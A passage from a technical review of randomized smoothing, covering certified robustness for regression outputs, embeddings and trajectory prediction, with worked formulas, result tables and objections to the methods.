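Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that both methods put the accepted range around the original model's output, even though the user receives the smoothed model's output. Moving the range to the smoothed output would invalidate the proofs. They also object that counting outputs only as inside or outside the range discards information, since an output just beyond the edge counts the same as one far outside it.

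Their own certificate uses the mean as the smoothed output $g(x)$ and bounds how far an attack can move it. The simplest version needs only the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs:

$$R = \sigma \sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)} .$$

Zhang and Frank derive this by working out the worst possible model with that variance, but there is also a shorter route. Let $w$ be the ratio of the noise density around the altered input to the density around the clean one. The shift in the mean is then the covariance between the model's noisy outputs and $w$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of $w$ is $e^{\|\delta\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1$, so

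$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)| \le \sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{\|\delta\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\tau$ gives the formula for $R$. With a noise level of 0.5, a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.2 and a variance $C$ of 0.04, $\tau^2/C$ is 1 and the radius $R$ is $0.5\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.416$.

The variance shows how much the outputs vary but not how the model responds to a small shift of the input. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate $G$, the length of the smoothed model's gradient. The largest possible shift at radius $R$ is then

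$$\sqrt{C - \sigma^2 G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} \;+\; R\,G .$$

The last term is the shift predicted from the gradient, and the first covers the rest of the shift. The certified radius is the $R$ at which the sum reaches the tolerance, which a computer finds by numerical search. In the same example, with a gradient norm of 0.1, using the gradient raises the radius from 0.416 to about 0.48.

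A smaller gradient doesn't always mean a larger radius:

| Gradient norm $G$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.416 |
| 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.33 | 0.416 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |

At 0.4, the largest value that the variance allows, the model must be exactly linear in the direction of the gradient, and therefore predictable. The worst case is in between, at about 0.33, and the variance-only formula must be based on that case. Because $G$ is estimated from samples, Zhang and Frank calculate a confidence interval for it and use the least favourable value in the interval.

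Known limits on the output can tighten the certificate further. A test of this version used a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees and 100 test images. The last two columns show the share of images for which the prediction was within 10 degrees of the truth and the certified radius was at least the stated value. Each method used the noise level that worked best for it.

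| Method | Mean radius | Correct and certified at 0.10 | At 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and limits | 0.090 | 57% | 2% |
| The same with the gradient | 0.210 | 95% | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 65% | 39% |

At noise levels of 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified nothing, because too few noisy outputs were within 10 degrees. The gradient method worked best at 0.75, the highest level tested. It also had a larger mean radius when estimating people's ages from photos with a tolerance of 6 years, at 2.15 compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing. But α-smoothing gave the larger radius for 24 of the 100 photos.

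The comparison sets both methods to 90%, but for α-smoothing this is the probability that the output stays in the range, while for Zhang and Frank's method it is the confidence in the estimates of the variance and gradient.

Their certificate isn't a strict proof either, because the confidence intervals are exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. For two of the 100 digits checked, PGD found a perturbation inside the certified radius that shifted the output by more than the tolerance, in one case at 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error, and two failures are fewer than the five they expected at 95% confidence. The certificate was cautious for most digits. Where PGD found a successful attack within its search limit, the perturbation averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. The true limit is somewhere between those two sizes, since PGD may have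 missed smaller attacks.

### Embeddings and other structured outputs

A median requires outputs that can be sorted, so it doesn't work for embeddings. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead takes the smoothed output to be the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. This requires only a distance between outputs, so it also works for images or sets.

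Suppose that, after any attack within the budget, a ball of radius $r$ around the clean centre still contains more than half of the noisy outputs. The attacked input has its own centre, and a ball of radius at most $r$ around it contains at least half of the same outputs. These two shares add up to more than the whole, so some output lies in both balls. By the triangle inequality, the two centres are at most $2r$ apart.

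Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound to $3r$. To find $r$, they draw new noisy copies of the clean input and make the ball large enough that it would still contain more than half of the outputs after an attack. With their settings, the ball has to contain about 87% of the clean input's noisy outputs if the attack budget equals the noise level $\sigma$, and about 98% if the budget is twice as large. For example, if 87% of an image's noisy embeddings lie within 0.1 of the centre, no perturbation of length $\sigma$ or less can move the smoothed embedding by more than 0.3.

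The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%, rather than with certainty, because the samples may be unrepresentative. If too few outputs from a fresh sample fall inside the chosen ball, the method abstains. For a face detector with attack budgets up to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the box under attack and the clean one.

Cosine distance satisfies only a weaker version of the triangle inequality, with an extra factor of 2, which makes the bound much looser. For a similar distance between images, Kumar and Goldstein get a bound of $10r$ instead of $3r$.

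Petrov and Kwiatkowska used center smoothing to check whether their adversarially fine-tuned encoders were really more robust. An attack can fail because training has made the gradients misleading, but a certificate doesn't use gradients. The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had better certificates than the original, and smoothed classifiers built on them had about three times the original's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935, so at least part of the improvement was real.

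Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify cosine similarity directly. Their smoothed encoder $\hat f$ averages the embeddings of the noisy copies, each scaled to length 1. Let $s$ be the average similarity between these embeddings and the clean embedding $f(x)$, and let $S = (1+s)/2$. Then for every perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

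provided the right-hand side is positive. With an average similarity of 0.9, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for a budget of half the noise level and 0.48 for a budget equal to it.

In the earlier identity check, Anna's photo was 20 degrees from her stored embedding and 90 from Ben's, and two embeddings matched if they were within 60 degrees. Suppose the certificate guarantees a similarity of at least 0.9, so an attack can move the photo's embedding by at most 26 degrees. The attacked photo is then at most 46 degrees from Anna's embedding and at least 64 from Ben's. It still matches Anna, which rules out dodging, and it can't match Ben, which rules out impersonating him. Guaranteeing 0.9 at a budget of a quarter of the noise level requires an average similarity of about 0.94.

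Xia and colleagues also give a formula for the radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5, but this allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, which would be too large to protect Anna. Ordinary encoders don't tolerate noise well enough for good certificates, so the researchers leave the encoder unchanged and add a small network that removes noise from the input before encoding and another that corrects the embedding afterwards.

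### Smoothing as a practical defence

A defender can also use smoothing without calculating a certificate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, using models that predict where another car will go from its recent movements. The attacker drives that car and changes its path by at most 0.25 to 1 metre to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The altered path must be one a real car could drive.

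The smoothed prediction is the average prediction over 20 noisy versions of the car's path. Schumann and colleagues added the noise to the car's positions or to its controls, such as acceleration. Noise on the controls produces smoother, more realistic paths. The table shows the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, first without an attack and then with the 1-metre attack. The noise level is 0.25 metres, and the models were not trained on noisy data.

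| Model and situation | No smoothing | Noise on positions | Noise on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 → 2.06 | 0.47 → 2.02 | 0.64 → 2.56 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 → 2.95 | 1.42 → 2.72 | 1.16 → 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 6.34 | 0.34 → 2.71 | 0.53 → 4.88 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.75 | 1.50 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

For left turns, adding noise to the controls halved ADAPT's error under attack without reducing the accuracy of its ordinary predictions, but it made Trajectron++ worse. Adding noise to the positions more than doubled ADAPT's error at roundabouts, with or without an attack. In the worst case, a higher level of control noise raised Trajectron++'s error under the weakest attack from 5.0 to 10.6 metres. Training Trajectron++ on noisy data reduced its error substantially, to 1.1 metres under the 1-metre attack at roundabouts.

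Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness. This is true if one picks the best setting for each model and situation after seeing the results, but a carmaker has to choose the setting in advance. The attacks also don't seem to account for the smoothing step, and an attacker who included it might do more damage.

### Objections and replies

A certificate applies only to the smoothed model, not the original. Using the smoothed model keeps the guarantee but makes its accuracy important. At roundabouts, even the mildest smoothing roughly tripled Trajectron++'s error without an attack. A large certified radius doesn't by itself show that a model is good, so certificates are more informative when reported with accuracy, as in Zhang and Frank's results.

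*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies per photo for the age estimates. Kumar and Goldstein normally used 10,000 for the prediction and a million for the certificate, and needed one to three minutes per input. That is too slow for a car in traffic, though acceptable for a weather forecast. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the network can process the copies in parallel. Other methods avoid sampling by tracing the range of possible values through each layer of the network, or by limiting the network's sensitivity in advance. However, they work only for certain network designs, and layer-by-layer tracing takes too much computation for large models.

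The user still has to choose a tolerance based on the application, as when scoring attacks. But a user who is unsure can compute the radius for several tolerances from the same samples. In the example with a noise level of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the variance-only radius is 0.24 for a tolerance of 0.1, 0.42 for 0.2 and 0.63 for 0.4.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can create a false sense of security, because an input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. The certificate doesn't reveal the attack, but it is still useful for a continuous output. As long as the attacker changed the input by no more than $R$, the clean input is within $R$ of the altered one. The user can then calculate the certificate for the input they received and conclude that the clean output was at most $\tau$ away from the output they got. This doesn't show that the clean output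 was correct.

Real attackers may not keep to an $L_2$ budget. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotating or shifting an image, which changes many pixels a lot while a person sees the same picture. Fog on a road has the same effect. Many tiny changes can also exceed the budget, because changing each of $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ gives an $L_2$ norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the 480 by 854 pixel colour photos in the camera test, an $L_2$ radius of 1 covers changes of only about a quarter of one brightness level (out of 255) if the attacker changes every pixel.

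The wind power models show how the number of inputs affects the noise required. If an attacker changes each of 8,500 wind speeds on a weather map by 0.5 metres per second, the perturbation has an $L_2$ norm of 46. When the tolerance equals the standard deviation of the noisy forecasts, the variance-only certificate needs a noise level of about 55 metres per second, which would obscure any real weather. If the model uses only eight wind speeds, one for each hour of the forecast, the same change to each has a norm of 1.4, and a noise level of 1.7 metres per second is enough.
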